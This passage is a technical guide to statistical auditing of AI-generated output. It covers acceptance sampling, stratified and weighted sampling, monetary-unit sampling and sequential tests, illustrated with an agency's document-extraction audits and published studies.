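Dodge and Romig's plans also specify what happens after a rejection. Inspectors check every remaining item in the batch and repair or replace the defective ones, a procedure called rectifying inspection. The average number of inspections per batch is then:

n + (N − n) · (1 − P_accept)

Here N is the batch size and P_accept the probability that the batch passes. With rectifying inspection, the plan with the smallest sample can be the most expensive. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, worked this out for batches of 1,000 with a rejectable rate of 3% and a consumer's risk of 10%, when the usual error rate is 0.45%:

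| Sample size | Errors allowed | Chance of a full check | Average inspections per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 210 | 3 | 1.6% | 223 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.6% | 255 |

All five plans give the same protection against a batch with 3% errors. The zero-error plan requires the most checking because it sends more than a quarter of ordinary batches to a full check. The plan that allows two errors requires the least.

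Rectifying inspection also limits the average error rate after inspection, which engineers call the average outgoing quality. For batches that arrive with an error rate of p, it is approximately:

p · P_accept · (N − n) / N

The average outgoing error rate is low when few errors come in, and also when many do, because most batches then fail and reviewers correct every error in them. The rate peaks between these extremes, and that peak is called the average outgoing quality limit (AOQL). In Dodge and Romig's example, with batches of 1,000, a sample of 145 and one error allowed in the sample, the average outgoing rate never exceeds 0.50%.

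For the agency, the plan with n = 132 has a limit of about 1.5%. The limit applies to the long-run average, so a single batch with 3% errors still has a 44% chance of passing without a full check. At the agency's usual error rate of 1%, reviewers would check about 4,100 documents a month on average, mostly because of the occasional full check, and the average error rate after review would fall only to 0.95%. The plan with n = 299 has a much lower limit of 0.12% because reviewers would check nearly everything, about 85,500 documents a month at the agency's usual rate. Both limits assume, as Dodge and Romig's do, that reviewers catch every error in the documents they check.

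### Taking a second sample

Under single sampling, reviewers inspect as many outputs from an obviously good batch as from a doubtful one. Under double sampling, they first inspect n₁ outputs. The office accepts the batch if they find no more than c₁ errors and rejects it if they find more than c₂. If the number is in between, they inspect another n₂ outputs, and the office accepts the batch if the total number of errors is no more than c₂.

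For the limits used above (1% acceptable, 5% rejectable), one suitable double plan has two samples of 88, with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 4. A batch with a 1% error rate needs the second sample only 22% of the time, so it takes 107 inspections on average, compared with 132 for the single plan. At a 3% error rate, the average rises to about 143 because the first sample is often inconclusive.

Dodge and Romig found that double plans generally saved more than 10% of the inspection required by single plans and could save as much as 50%, mostly with large batches and low error rates. Klie and colleagues calculated that a double plan usually took at least as many inspections as a single one, unless reviewers stopped partway through the second sample once they had found too many errors. The two results are compatible because Dodge and Romig's 1941 figures include the full checks of rejected batches, while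 Klie and colleagues count only the samples.

In a factory, double sampling interrupted work and required extra handling. Software can draw a second sample of documents with no extra effort, so the method is more attractive for AI output if reviewers are available at short notice. In a sequential plan, the auditor decides after every document whether to continue.

### Deciding is not estimating

Dodge and Romig stressed that the number of defects in the sample only determines what to do with the batch and is not an estimate of the batch's quality. An "accept" verdict is therefore weaker evidence of quality than it may seem.

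The consumer's risk is the probability that the plan accepts a bad batch, which differs from the probability that an accepted batch is bad. Suppose 100 batches arrive, 90 with a 1% error rate and ten with a 5% error rate. The plan with n = 132 accepts about 86 of the good batches and one of the bad ones, so about 1% of accepted batches are bad. If 90 of the 100 batches are bad, the plan accepts about nine or ten good batches and nine bad ones, so nearly half of the accepted batches are bad. The consumer's risk is 9.9% in both cases. Klie and colleagues confuse the two probabilities when they describe β as the chance that an accepted batch has an error rate below p_a.

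Estimating how often a flaw occurs can take more inspection than ruling out a particular rate. Mohl and colleagues allowed for about 200 transcripts to estimate a flaw's rate to within five percentage points, provided the rate was no more than 10%, whereas ruling out a rate of 5% had taken 59.

### Tests on annotated data

Klie and colleagues brought acceptance sampling to data annotation, in which people label texts or images to train and test AI models. Among the annotation projects they reviewed, the few that reported an error rate did not justify their sample sizes. Klie and colleagues' strict standard had an acceptable error rate of 1%, a rejectable rate of 3%, and risks of 1% and 10%. Their relaxed standard had rates of 2% and 5%, and risks of 5% and 20%. They compared sampling plans for these standards with confidence intervals that estimate the error rate to within one percentage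 point (strict) or two (relaxed).

They then simulated 1,000 audits of each of two datasets whose errors other researchers had already counted. CoNLL 2003, a set of news sentences with names marked, had errors in 6.4% of its sentences, and the plans rejected it almost every time under both standards. IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, had an error rate of 2.0%. Under the strict standard, this rate is between the acceptable and rejectable rates, and the plans accepted the dataset in some audits and rejected it in others.

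The savings of up to 50% come mainly from sequential plans that stop early. For IMDB under the strict standard, a confidence interval required 992 inspections, even assuming a favourable 1% error rate. A single plan required 682, and the best sequential plan averaged 462. Under the relaxed standard, the single plan required 305 inspections, more than the 260 for an interval. However, the published single plans are larger than the stated limits require. The search described above gives a single plan with fewer than 600 inspections for the strict standard, and one with about 226 inspections and eight allowed errors for the relaxed standard. A single plan can therefore save a useful amount, though less than half.

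Because the method assumes independent errors, Klie and colleagues recommend sampling whole sentences or images instead of the individual labels within them, as the agency does with whole documents. They did not test the plans in a live annotation project.

As a rule of thumb, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends a default audit of 100 items for text that a language model has labelled. If all 100 are right, the auditor can rule out error rates above 3% at a 5% risk, which may be enough for research on broad trends but not for an office that promises 99% accuracy. Under the paper's protocol, auditors also deliberately include difficult cases, so the sample is not purely random and this calculation does not strictly apply.

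### Rejecting output that is cheap to rerun

A factory that rejects a batch has to scrap it, sort it or send it back, but an office can rerun the model on 90,000 documents overnight and submit the new output to the same test. Rerunning helps if someone has found the cause of the errors and changed the prompt or the model. Otherwise, repeated attempts only raise the chance of accepting a bad batch. If each rerun produces a new batch with a 5% error rate, the plan with n = 132 accepts each one with a probability of 9.9%. The chance that at least one passes is 41% in five attempts and 65% in ten.

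The office can prevent this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and dividing the consumer's risk among them. With three attempts and a total risk of 5%, a zero-error plan for a rejectable rate of 1% needs 408 clean documents each time instead of 299. Every attempt also needs a new random sample, because the old one no longer represents the batch if the office adjusts the prompt until those documents come out right. Correcting only the errors found in the sample leaves most of the batch's errors in place. In a batch of 90,000 with a 5% error rate, correcting the seven or so errors in a sample of 132 leaves about 4,490.

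Cheap reruns also remove an incentive that made the original method work. Dodge and Romig reported that the cost of full checks pushed manufacturers to find the causes of defects, and that long-run outgoing error rates therefore rarely exceeded half the theoretical limit. An office gets this benefit only if a rejection creates work for the people who maintain the system, such as a full human review or a written explanation of the errors.

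An auditor may also learn nothing about a particular batch from its rejection. If the same model processes the same kind of document every month, all batches have about the same error rate, and chance decides which ones fail. *Statistical Quality Control* gives the example of a process with a steady 4% defect rate, whose output is sold in batches of 50. Inspectors check five items from each batch and reject the batch if any of them is defective. They reject 18.5% of the batches, yet the accepted ones still have 3.6% defects, and the uninspected items in the rejected batches are hardly any worse. The accepted batches are slightly better than the 4% average only because their five inspected items are all good.

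Acceptance sampling is most useful when quality varies between batches, such as after a model change or when a new supplier sends documents. Dodge and Romig themselves thought inspection would often be unnecessary if quality could be held steady. For a stable AI system, the office learns more by combining samples from several batches to estimate their common error rate. It can then decide whether that rate is low enough.

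### Rare and severe errors

Suppose nine of the agency's 90,000 released documents would send a payment to the wrong person. A random sample of 299 has a 97% chance of missing all nine. The batch could easily pass, and the office would have learned almost nothing about the errors it most wants to catch.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same calculation for safety tests, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful answers from a model. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, a test with 520 independent prompts will find no harmful answers 59% of the time. To bring that below 5%, evaluators need 2,995 prompts, and for a rate of one in 10,000 they need 29,956. A clean result is also weak evidence for one low rate over another. If rates of 0.1% and 0.05% seem equally likely beforehand, 520 clean answers only reduce the probability of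 the higher one from 50% to 44%. At a rate of 1%, 520 prompts would almost always reveal the problem, so a clean result is strong evidence against failures that common.

Sampling alone becomes impractical when the failure rate to be certified is extremely low. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure. It proposes proving mathematically that most inputs cannot cause a failure and sampling only from the rest. If the unproven part makes up a share w of all cases, the required sample is w times its original size.

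Document extraction sometimes allows a similar step. Suppose the agency wants to rule out an error rate of one wrong payment amount per 10,000 documents, and software can match 95% of the amounts exactly against an independent ledger. Any wrong amounts must be in the remaining 5%, so the error rate to rule out there is one in 500. That takes about 1,500 clean documents from this group instead of 29,956 from the whole batch. The saving depends on the ledger being right, because the sample no longer tests the matched documents.

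Where no such check exists, an office should not rely on sampling for errors it cannot tolerate. Dodge and Romig excluded vital characteristics from their tables when inspecting every item was feasible. In an AI pipeline, a person could confirm the payee and amount on every payment above a certain size, while a sampling plan covers the other fields. If reviewers find a severe error in a sample, the office should investigate it even when the total number of errors is within the acceptance number, because one such error in 132 documents suggests hundreds more among 90,000.

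## Choosing which outputs to inspect

The sampling plans above give every output in a batch the same chance of inspection. An office can often estimate an error rate more precisely with the same number of inspections by checking some kinds of output more heavily than others. Confidence scores can guide this choice even when they are inaccurate as probabilities, as long as outputs are still selected at random and the calculation corrects for their unequal chances of selection.

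### Sampling within score groups

Stratified sampling divides the outputs into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The overall estimate is the average of the error rates found in the strata, weighted by their sizes:

p̂ = Σ W_h · p̂_h

Here W_h is stratum h's share of all outputs, and p̂_h is the error rate in the sample from it.

Suppose the agency has not yet reviewed any of its 100,000 documents and can inspect 1,000. It checks 691 high-confidence documents and finds seven errors, then checks 309 low-confidence ones and finds 62. The estimated error rate for all the documents is 0.9 · 7/691 + 0.1 · 62/309, or 2.9%. The raw error rate in the sample is higher, at 69 in 1,000, or 6.9%, because low-confidence documents make up 31% of the sample but only 10% of the output.

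Choi and colleagues point out that this estimator does not need calibrated scores. The scores only sort the documents into strata. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of its stratum's error rate no matter how the office formed the stratum, and the office knows W_h exactly because it can count the documents. If every 0.999 became 0.6, the same documents would be in the same stratum and the estimate would not change. Even random scores would leave the estimate unbiased, but the strata would then have similar error rates, so separating them would gain nothing.

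The random draw is essential. Without it, the inspections would support only the wide limits that Choi and colleagues derive by counting every unchecked output first as right and then as wrong. If reviewers check a fraction f_h of stratum h, those limits are:

Σ W_h · f_h · p̂_h and Σ W_h · (f_h · p̂_h + 1 − f_h)

For the agency's 1,000 inspections, they are 0.07% and 99.07%. Because the agency chose the documents at random, it can instead report a 95% confidence interval of about 2.1% to 3.7%.

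### Dividing the inspections among the strata

The variance of the stratified estimate depends on how many inspections each stratum gets:

Var(p̂) = Σ W_h² · (1 − n_h/N_h) · S_h² / n_h

N_h is the number of outputs in stratum h, n_h is the number inspected, and S_h² is the variance of correctness within the stratum, which is close to p_h(1 − p_h). The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

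Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the inspections as it has of the outputs, while equal allocation gives every stratum the same number. Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, makes n_h proportional to N_h · S_h. This minimises the variance for a given total. For the agency's 1,000 inspections, the true error rates give these results:

| Method | High-confidence documents | Low-confidence documents | Standard error (points) | Simple random inspections needed to match it |
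|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 900 | about 100 | 0.53 | 1,000 |
| Proportional | 900 | 100 | 0.50 | 1,130 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 0.44 | 1,460 |
| Neyman | 691 | 309 | 0.41 | 1,680 |

The best design assigns most of its inspections to high-confidence documents, even though 99% of them are right, because there are nine times as many of them as low-confidence ones. A small mistake about their error rate therefore shifts the overall estimate a lot. A single low-confidence document is more uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.40 compared with 0.10, but multiplying each group's size by its standard deviation still gives a ratio of about 2.2 to 1 in favour of the high-confidence group. If the agency reversed the split and checked 691 low-confidence documents, the standard error would rise to 0.53 percentage points, no better than simple random sampling.

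Equal allocation does well here because its 1 to 1 ratio happens to be closer to 2.2 to 1 than proportional allocation's 9 to 1, but it can do badly with other strata. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 80.54% of which were right. They sorted the answers into five bands of stated confidence and merged neighbouring bands until each held at least 25 answers. They then drew 5,000 samples for each design and compared the estimates with the known accuracy. With 200 labels, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation. Simple random sampling, which ignores the confidence scores, would have an error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was less accurate than not using the scores.

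The difference comes from the number and size of the strata. Most of GPT-5.5's answers fell into one or two bands. With four or five bands, equal allocation gives the largest only 40 or 50 of the 200 labels, even though that band largely determines the overall accuracy. The agency has just two strata, so equal allocation still gives the larger one half of the inspections, and the smaller one varies enough to justify many.

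Proportional allocation nearly matched Neyman allocation in the simulation without using any knowledge of the strata's error rates. It also minimises Hoeffding's bound on the chance that the estimate is off by ε or more, 2 · exp(−2ε² / Σ(W_h²/n_h)), which holds for any error rates. The bound is loose, though. For the agency's 1,000 inspections, it gives a 95% margin of 4.3 points, whereas the usual approximation gives 1.0.

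### When the scores set the quotas

Neyman allocation requires the variance within each stratum, which nobody knows before the audit. Calculating it from overconfident scores would leave the estimate unbiased but could make it much less precise. The agency's high-confidence scores imply an error rate of 0.1%, so this method would give the high-confidence group 416 inspections, and the standard error would be 0.47 points. If those scores averaged 0.9999, the group would get only 184 inspections and the standard error would rise to 0.67 points, which is worse than with simple random sampling.

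Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on real data in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They used existing human judgments of 19 question-answering systems' answers to the same 1,000 questions, and simulated audits with 250 labels per system. An automatic score estimated whether the evidence cited in an answer supported it. For most of the systems, sorting the answers into ten bins by score and sampling from each bin in proportion to its size was enough to cut the mean squared error by more than half compared with simple random sampling.

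Setting the quotas from the scores reduced the mean squared error further for 13 of the 19 systems, by up to 49.5%, but raised it for the other six, by up to 71.7%. In the worst case, the scores in the top bin were almost 1, so the rule cut that bin's quota from 25 labels to five, but only 77% of the answers in it were supported. In the best case, the five lowest bins contained no variation, and the rule moved labels from them to bins where they were useful.

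Making the scores less extreme is an easy safeguard. When Liu and colleagues moved the predicted probabilities towards the middle, the error fell in 20 of 27 tests. Making the probabilities more extreme raised the error in 26. Using more strata can also increase the error when there are few labels. In one dataset with four types of task, 100 labels were spread over ten bins per type, so 30 of the 40 strata had only two labels each. The error was smaller with five bins per type.

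A pilot sample could replace the guess with evidence. Choi and colleagues describe a design in which reviewers check ten outputs per stratum and the office uses the results to allocate the remaining inspections. However, pooling the pilot outputs with the later ones tends to understate a low error rate. If the pilot happens to find no errors in a stratum, the office inspects few more outputs there, so the pilot keeps a large weight in the stratum's average. A pilot that happens to find several errors leads to many more inspections, which reduce its weight.

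To avoid this bias, Choi and colleagues let the pilot outputs represent only themselves:

p̂_h = (x_h + (N_h − m_h) · p̂_2h) / N_h

Here x_h is the number of errors among the m_h pilot outputs, and p̂_2h is the error rate in the second sample. This estimator is less precise because the pilot contributes almost nothing to the estimate for outputs outside the pilot. Liu and colleagues tested it with quotas learned from a pilot that used about a fifth of the labels. Its error was larger than that of a single proportional sample for all 19 systems. Pooling had a lower average error, but its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time.

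Among more elaborate methods, *TS-Neyman* (2026) updates the allocation as labels arrive, and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) estimates the variation by running a smaller model ten times on each input. An office that audits every month can more simply use last month's error rates in place of a pilot. This requires no extra work, and because the rates come from different documents, they cannot bias this month's estimate. Without such records, proportional sampling in five to ten score groups is a sound default. Liu and colleagues also tried using the numerical scores to adjust the final estimate, but with outputs already sorted into ten bins, even the best possible linear adjustment reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%.

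An office choosing between systems has another reason to start with proportional sampling. At 250 labels per system, simulated audits identified the best of the 19 systems 99.1% of the time with proportional quotas and 97.2% of the time with score-based quotas, even though the score-based quotas gave more precise estimates for most individual systems.

### Giving each output its own chance of selection

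Strata are a special case of a more general method. An office can give each output i its own selection probability π_i and later divide by that probability. With y_i equal to 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, the estimated number of errors is the sum over the inspected outputs:

Σ y_i / π_i

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. The agency sampled 691 high-confidence documents and 309 low-confidence ones. Each high-confidence document had a 0.77% chance of selection, so it represents about 130 documents. Each low-confidence document had a 3.09% chance, so it represents about 32. The seven errors among the high-confidence documents and the 62 among the low-confidence ones therefore represent a total of about 2,920 errors, which gives the same 2.9% error rate as before.

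The estimate is unbiased only if every output that could be wrong has some chance of selection. Very small chances can make the estimate vary widely from sample to sample. A wrong output with a selection probability of one in 10,000 adds 10,000 errors to the estimate if it is drawn and none if it isn't.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing company Pinterest estimates the share of each day's views that went to content that breaks a given policy. Because such content is rare, Pinterest makes each item's selection probability roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from its safety models. If two items have equal views and scores of 0.9 and 0.01, the first is about 90 times as likely to enter the sample but counts about one ninetieth as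 much in the estimate.

A language model, not the risk score, labels the sampled items, and policy experts check its work. If the risk scores get worse, the intervals tend to widen, but the reweighting still prevents bias from the selection. When Pinterest changes the scoring model, it checks that estimates made with the old and new scores agree within sampling error. The company uses 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy. In three policy areas, adding the risk score made the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11.4 times as high as sampling by views alone.

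That factor does not measure the gain in precision. The agency's equal allocation would find about 105 errors in 1,000 inspections and Neyman allocation only 69, yet Neyman allocation gives the more precise estimate. Dobi and colleagues monitor the effective sample size, (Σ a_i)² / Σ a_i², where a_i is the weight of each sampled item. A low value means that a few items dominate the estimate. But the measure reflects only the precision lost to uneven weights and leaves out the precision gained by inspecting more where errors vary more. The agency's Neyman sample has an effective size of 830 by this formula, although it is as precise as 1,680 simple random inspections.

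### Sampling in proportion to money or harm

A count of errors gives a wrong payment of £50,000 the same weight as one of £5. If the office wants to know how much money the errors affect, it should select each payment with probability proportional to its value.

Financial auditors use monetary-unit sampling to select items in proportion to their value. The FRC describes the sampling unit as the individual pound. The auditor selects pounds at random and examines the invoices or balances that contain them, so an invoice for £50,000 is 10,000 times as likely to be selected as one for £5. Each selection represents the same amount of money, so the share of selected pounds that fall in wrong items estimates the share of all the money in wrong items.

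The FRC entered a population worth £31.5 million and a planning misstatement of £1.2 million into the calculators of the seven audit firms it studied. The calculators gave sample sizes of 71 to 79. The zero-error formula from acceptance sampling gives 78 for a rejectable rate of 3.8% (1.2 out of 31.5) and a consumer's risk of 5%. If the auditor makes 78 selections at equal intervals along the running total, the sample is certain to include every item worth more than about £404,000.

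If the office uses the amounts extracted by the AI to set the selection probabilities, an invoice for £95,000 that the model misread as £95 will have almost no chance of inspection. Using an independent figure, such as the amount in a payment ledger, avoids this. If no such figure is available, the office should draw part of the sample without regard to the amounts.

The same approach works for other kinds of harm if the office can quantify the possible damage before it sees the errors. Pinterest uses views, and a hospital might use the number of patients whose treatment depends on a record.

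*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) chose outputs to inspect using both the money at stake and the predicted chance of error. AI models had classified 121,070 short descriptions of grants to American universities as research or not. Many grants share a description, and the single word "Education" covered 45,082 of them, worth $13.9 billion, so one wrong label could greatly distort the total. Koomullil applied Neyman allocation to individual descriptions by making each one's selection probability proportional to the money it represents multiplied by √(f(1 − f)), where f is the predicted probability that it describes research.

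The design's accuracy depended on the predictions. When Koomullil tested it on texts that people had already labelled, with predictions calibrated on separate human labels, 100 inspections gave a typical error of $0.16 billion in the research total, compared with $0.32 billion for sampling by money alone. In another test, with a larger pool and uncalibrated predictions, the combined design had an error of $2.39 billion, compared with $1.31 billion for sampling by money alone. Most of the uncalibrated predictions were close to 0 or 1, so texts with confident but wrong predictions were rarely sampled, and had huge weights when they were.

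Basing half of the selection probability on money alone reduced the $2.39 billion error to $1.41 billion. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) similarly blends score-based and uniform sampling, using an estimate of the uncertainty scores' quality. Liu and colleagues tested a version of that method on the 19 question-answering systems. It beat its own uniform sampling for 18 of them, but beat proportional sampling in score groups for only four. An office without well-tested predictions should therefore sample by money or harm and leave predicted error out of the selection probabilities.

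### Measuring and repairing

The sample that is best for estimating errors finds relatively few of them. The agency's Neyman sample finds about 69 errors, while 1,000 inspections of low-confidence documents alone would find about 200. But Koomullil notes that a rule such as "most uncertain first" gives the unread texts no chance of selection, so it allows no unbiased estimate for them without added assumptions.

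An office that uses one set of reviews for both purposes can get the error rate wrong if it doesn't correct for how the outputs were selected. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Digital Inventory of Cultural Heritage & Traditional Knowledge* (Situngkir, 2026) presents a system that collects entries for an Indonesian digital library. The system sends reviewers more of the low-confidence and culturally sensitive entries, then estimates the error rate of the whole collection with a Wilson interval. Its formulas contain no weights to correct for the entries' unequal chances of selection. If the agency omitted the weights with its equal allocation, it would report an error rate of 10.5% with a 95% interval of 8.7% to 12.6%, although the true rate is 2.9%.

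The opposite mistake is to review only the uncertain outputs and treat the rest as correct. Koomullil tested this with a rule that accepted nearly all the machine labels. Those labels were wrong for 2.6% of the dollars they covered, and people checked only the remaining texts. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true total at most 8% of the time because the intervals didn't account for errors among the accepted labels.

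The US Internal Revenue Service selects returns separately for estimating underreported tax and for finding unpaid tax. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), it audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year to make the estimate. It chooses other returns because they seem likely to reveal unpaid tax, and it leaves those audits out of the estimate. The random audits also supply the training data for the model that picks the suspicious returns.

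Henderson and colleagues used past tax audits to test whether one sample could both raise revenue and estimate underpayment across all returns. Auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment and using a model to estimate the rest raised a lot of revenue but gave substantially biased estimates. Choosing a small share of the returns at random greatly reduced the bias but was not guaranteed to remove it. They also proposed a design that groups returns by predicted risk, samples at random with higher probabilities for riskier groups, and weights each return by the inverse of its selection probability. This design gave unbiased estimates and raised comparable revenue, but the estimates varied more. For most offices, separate samples seem better because they are easier to explain and a mistake in the recorded probabilities cannot distort the estimate.

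The agency should first decide how precisely it needs to know the error rate and set aside enough random inspections to reach that precision. It can use the rest of the budget for repairs. If it reviews all 10,000 low-confidence documents and a random sample of 1,000 high-confidence ones, it can estimate the overall error rate before repairs with a standard error of 0.28 percentage points.

If the agency can review only 10,000 documents, using 1,000 of those reviews for measurement leaves 1,000 low-confidence documents out of the repair work. Reviewers would then fix about 190 fewer of the 2,000 errors. The loss would be smaller if they skipped the documents with the highest confidence scores in that group. The skipped documents must stay in the pool from which the random sample is drawn. The loss matters less as the volume grows, because 1,000 random inspections would give about the same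 precision for ten times as many documents.

### Fixing the outputs before the draw

The office should store the final outputs and their scores before it selects any for inspection. If it draws the sample first, someone can correct the chosen documents or rerun them with a better model, and the sample will have fewer errors than the rest. For the same reason, the people who run the system should not be able to predict the selection. If the office checks every hundredth document, anyone who knows the rule can take extra care with those documents. A regular interval can also coincide with a pattern in the work, such as a cover sheet after every 99 pages.

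An auditor can also bias a random sample by drawing again after a bad result. If the true error rate is 1%, there is a 75% chance that at least one of three random samples of 100 outputs contains no errors. To prevent this, the office can store the outputs first, then obtain a random seed from a source such as a public lottery, use it to select the sample, and publish it with the result. Anyone with the stored list of outputs can then repeat the draw.

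The office also needs to record each output's selection probability when it is drawn, because weights calculated later would be wrong if the scores had changed. Reviewers should keep every sampled document in the sample, even if the scan is hard to read or the file is missing, because such documents may well have a higher error rate than their replacements. If reviewers cannot settle a case, the office can calculate the error rate twice, counting the unresolved documents first as right and then as wrong.

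## Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

A fixed plan of 132 documents makes reviewers read all 132 even if the first hundred are clean. A sequential plan can let them stop sooner, but the office cannot keep repeating an ordinary test until it gets the result it wants, because such tests assume a sample size chosen in advance.

### Why repeated looks mislead

Suppose the agency wants to rule out an error rate of 5% at a 5% risk. It can inspect 59 documents and allow no errors, 93 and allow one, 124 and allow two, 153 and allow three, or 181 and allow four. Each plan is valid if the agency commits to it beforehand.

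Now suppose the agency checks 59 items, finds an error, carries on to 93, finds another, and continues in this way, accepting the batch as soon as it satisfies any of the five plans. A batch with 5% errors passes the first plan 4.8% of the time. Its probability of having passed rises to 7.5% by the second plan and 11.7% by the fifth, because each extra look is another opportunity for a bad batch to pass by chance.

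Repeatedly checking accumulating data also inflates false positives in medical trials. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a case in which ten unadjusted looks raised a nominal 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%. Requiring a significance level of 1.07% at each look would have kept the overall rate at 5%. That correction works only if the researchers fix the number and timing of looks beforehand.

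Each additional look at the data raises the chance of a false positive. In a simulation in *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022), an analyst ran a test with a nominal 10% error risk after every new observation, and the false-positive rate reached about 70% after 500 observations. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that the rate can reach 100% if the analyst can keep collecting data indefinitely. Looking less often doesn't solve the problem. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found severely inflated false positives in simulated survey experiments with no real effect, even when the results were checked only after every ten respondents.

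### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that allows a look after every inspection. His sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, compares how well two error rates explain the results so far. With the acceptable rate p_a, the rejectable rate p_r, and k errors in n inspections, the likelihood ratio is:

Λ = (p_r / p_a)^k · ((1 − p_r) / (1 − p_a))^(n − k)

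The office rejects the batch when Λ reaches an upper boundary A, accepts it when Λ falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise inspects another document.

Every sequence of results that ends in rejection is at least A times as probable at the rejectable rate as at the acceptable rate. Adding the probabilities of these sequences shows that the chance of rejecting a bad batch (1 − β) must be at least A times the chance of rejecting a good one (α), so A can be at most (1 − β)/α. The same reasoning for acceptance shows that B must be at least β/(1 − α). Wald used these limits as the boundaries. Because Λ usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it, the actual risks differ somewhat from the chosen ones, but they cannot exceed α/(1 − β) and β/(1 − α).

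Taking logarithms turns the test into a running score. For an acceptable rate of 1%, a rejectable rate of 5%, a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 10%:

- Each error adds ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.609.
- Each correct document subtracts ln(0.99/0.95) = 0.041.
- The office rejects the batch at ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.890 or above.
- It accepts the batch at ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.251 or below.

A run without errors reaches the lower boundary after 55 inspections. Each error postpones acceptance by about 40 more, since that many correct documents are needed to cancel it. Reviewers don't have to calculate anything, because the office can print the whole test as a table:

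| Errors so far | Reject if the latest error came by inspection | Accept at inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 55 |
| 1 | – | 95 |
| 2 | 9 | 135 |
| 3 | 49 | 175 |
| 4 | 90 | 215 |

Wald also gave an approximate formula for the average number of inspections at a true error rate p:

(P_accept · ln B + (1 − P_accept) · ln A) / (1.609p − 0.041(1 − p))

The numerator is the average score at the end of the test, and the denominator is the average change per inspection. The formula gives 81 inspections at an error rate of 1% and 58 at 5%. These figures are too low because the formula leaves out the overshoot. The overshoot is large here because a single error moves the score more than halfway from zero to the upper boundary. Exact calculation gives the averages below. For a fair comparison, reviewers using the fixed plan stop at the fourth error, which settles the verdict.

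| True error rate | Sequential test accepts | Average inspections, sequential | Average inspections, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | almost 100% | 57 | 132 |
| 1% | 97% | 85 | 131 |
| 2.5% | 60% | 118 | 115 |
| 5% | 10% | 71 | 77 |

The sequential test saves the most inspections on good batches and few on bad ones, because a fixed plan with early stopping also ends quickly when a batch is bad. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equal or lower risks of a wrong decision needs fewer inspections on average at either of the two chosen error rates. Their proof doesn't cover the error rates in between.

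When the error rate is about 2.5%, errors raise the score as fast as correct documents lower it, so the score crosses a boundary only by chance. About 34% of such batches are still undecided after 132 inspections, and 7% after 255. An office that has to schedule its reviewers can limit the number of inspections per batch. If it stops at 215 and rejects every batch still undecided, the producer's risk is 4.8% and the consumer's risk is 9.9%, both within the original limits.

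Wald's test assumes a very large batch. In *Item-by-item sampling for promotional purposes*, Spencer and Kevan de Lopez (2017) dealt with small databases, where the sample can be a sizeable share of the records. They used the hypergeometric distribution and a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every possible number of errors as equally likely. To claim a 95% probability that no more than 5% of 300 records are wrong, an office must inspect 50 records if it finds no errors, 77 if it finds one, or 101 if it finds two. They recognised that each stopping point gives another chance of a false claim. With a maximum of 103 inspections, they put the chance of a false claim below 10% for true error rates above 5%. The 95% depends on the starting assumption about the number of errors, so the guarantee is weaker than the figure might suggest to a client.

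### Betting against an error rate

Wald's test requires the auditor to choose two error rates in advance. A more flexible family of methods treats an audit as a series of bets. To show that a batch's error rate is below m, the auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and bets that each document will be correct, at odds that would be fair if the error rate were exactly m. If the £1 still grows into a large sum, the error rate is probably below m.

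Let X be 1 if the next document is wrong and 0 if it is right. The auditor's wealth W changes by this rule:

W_new = W_old · (1 + λ(m − X))

The stake λ can range from 0 to 1/(1 − m), where the upper limit keeps the wealth from going negative. If the true error rate is m, the average of m − X is zero, so the expected wealth stays the same whatever the stake. If the true rate is higher than m, the expected wealth shrinks.

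Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often luck alone can make the auditor rich:

P(W ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Suppose the auditor quits on reaching £20. Fair bets cannot raise expected wealth above the initial £1, even if the auditor chooses when to quit. The auditor can therefore reach £20 at most one time in 20, because reaching it more often would push expected wealth above £1. Since the inequality covers every moment of the audit, the auditor can stop for any reason, including a deadline, an empty budget or a promising result. The auditor can also change the stake after every document, as long as they set it before seeing the next result.

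The choice of stake affects only how fast the evidence accumulates. Here are three constant stakes for ruling out a 5% error rate at a 5% risk, which requires £20:

| Stake λ | Correct document multiplies wealth by | Error multiplies wealth by | Inspections with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.053 | 1.053 | 0 | 59 | never | never |
| 0.842 | 1.042 | 0.2 | 73 | 113 | 153 |
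| 0.5 | 1.025 | 0.525 | 122 | 149 | 176 |

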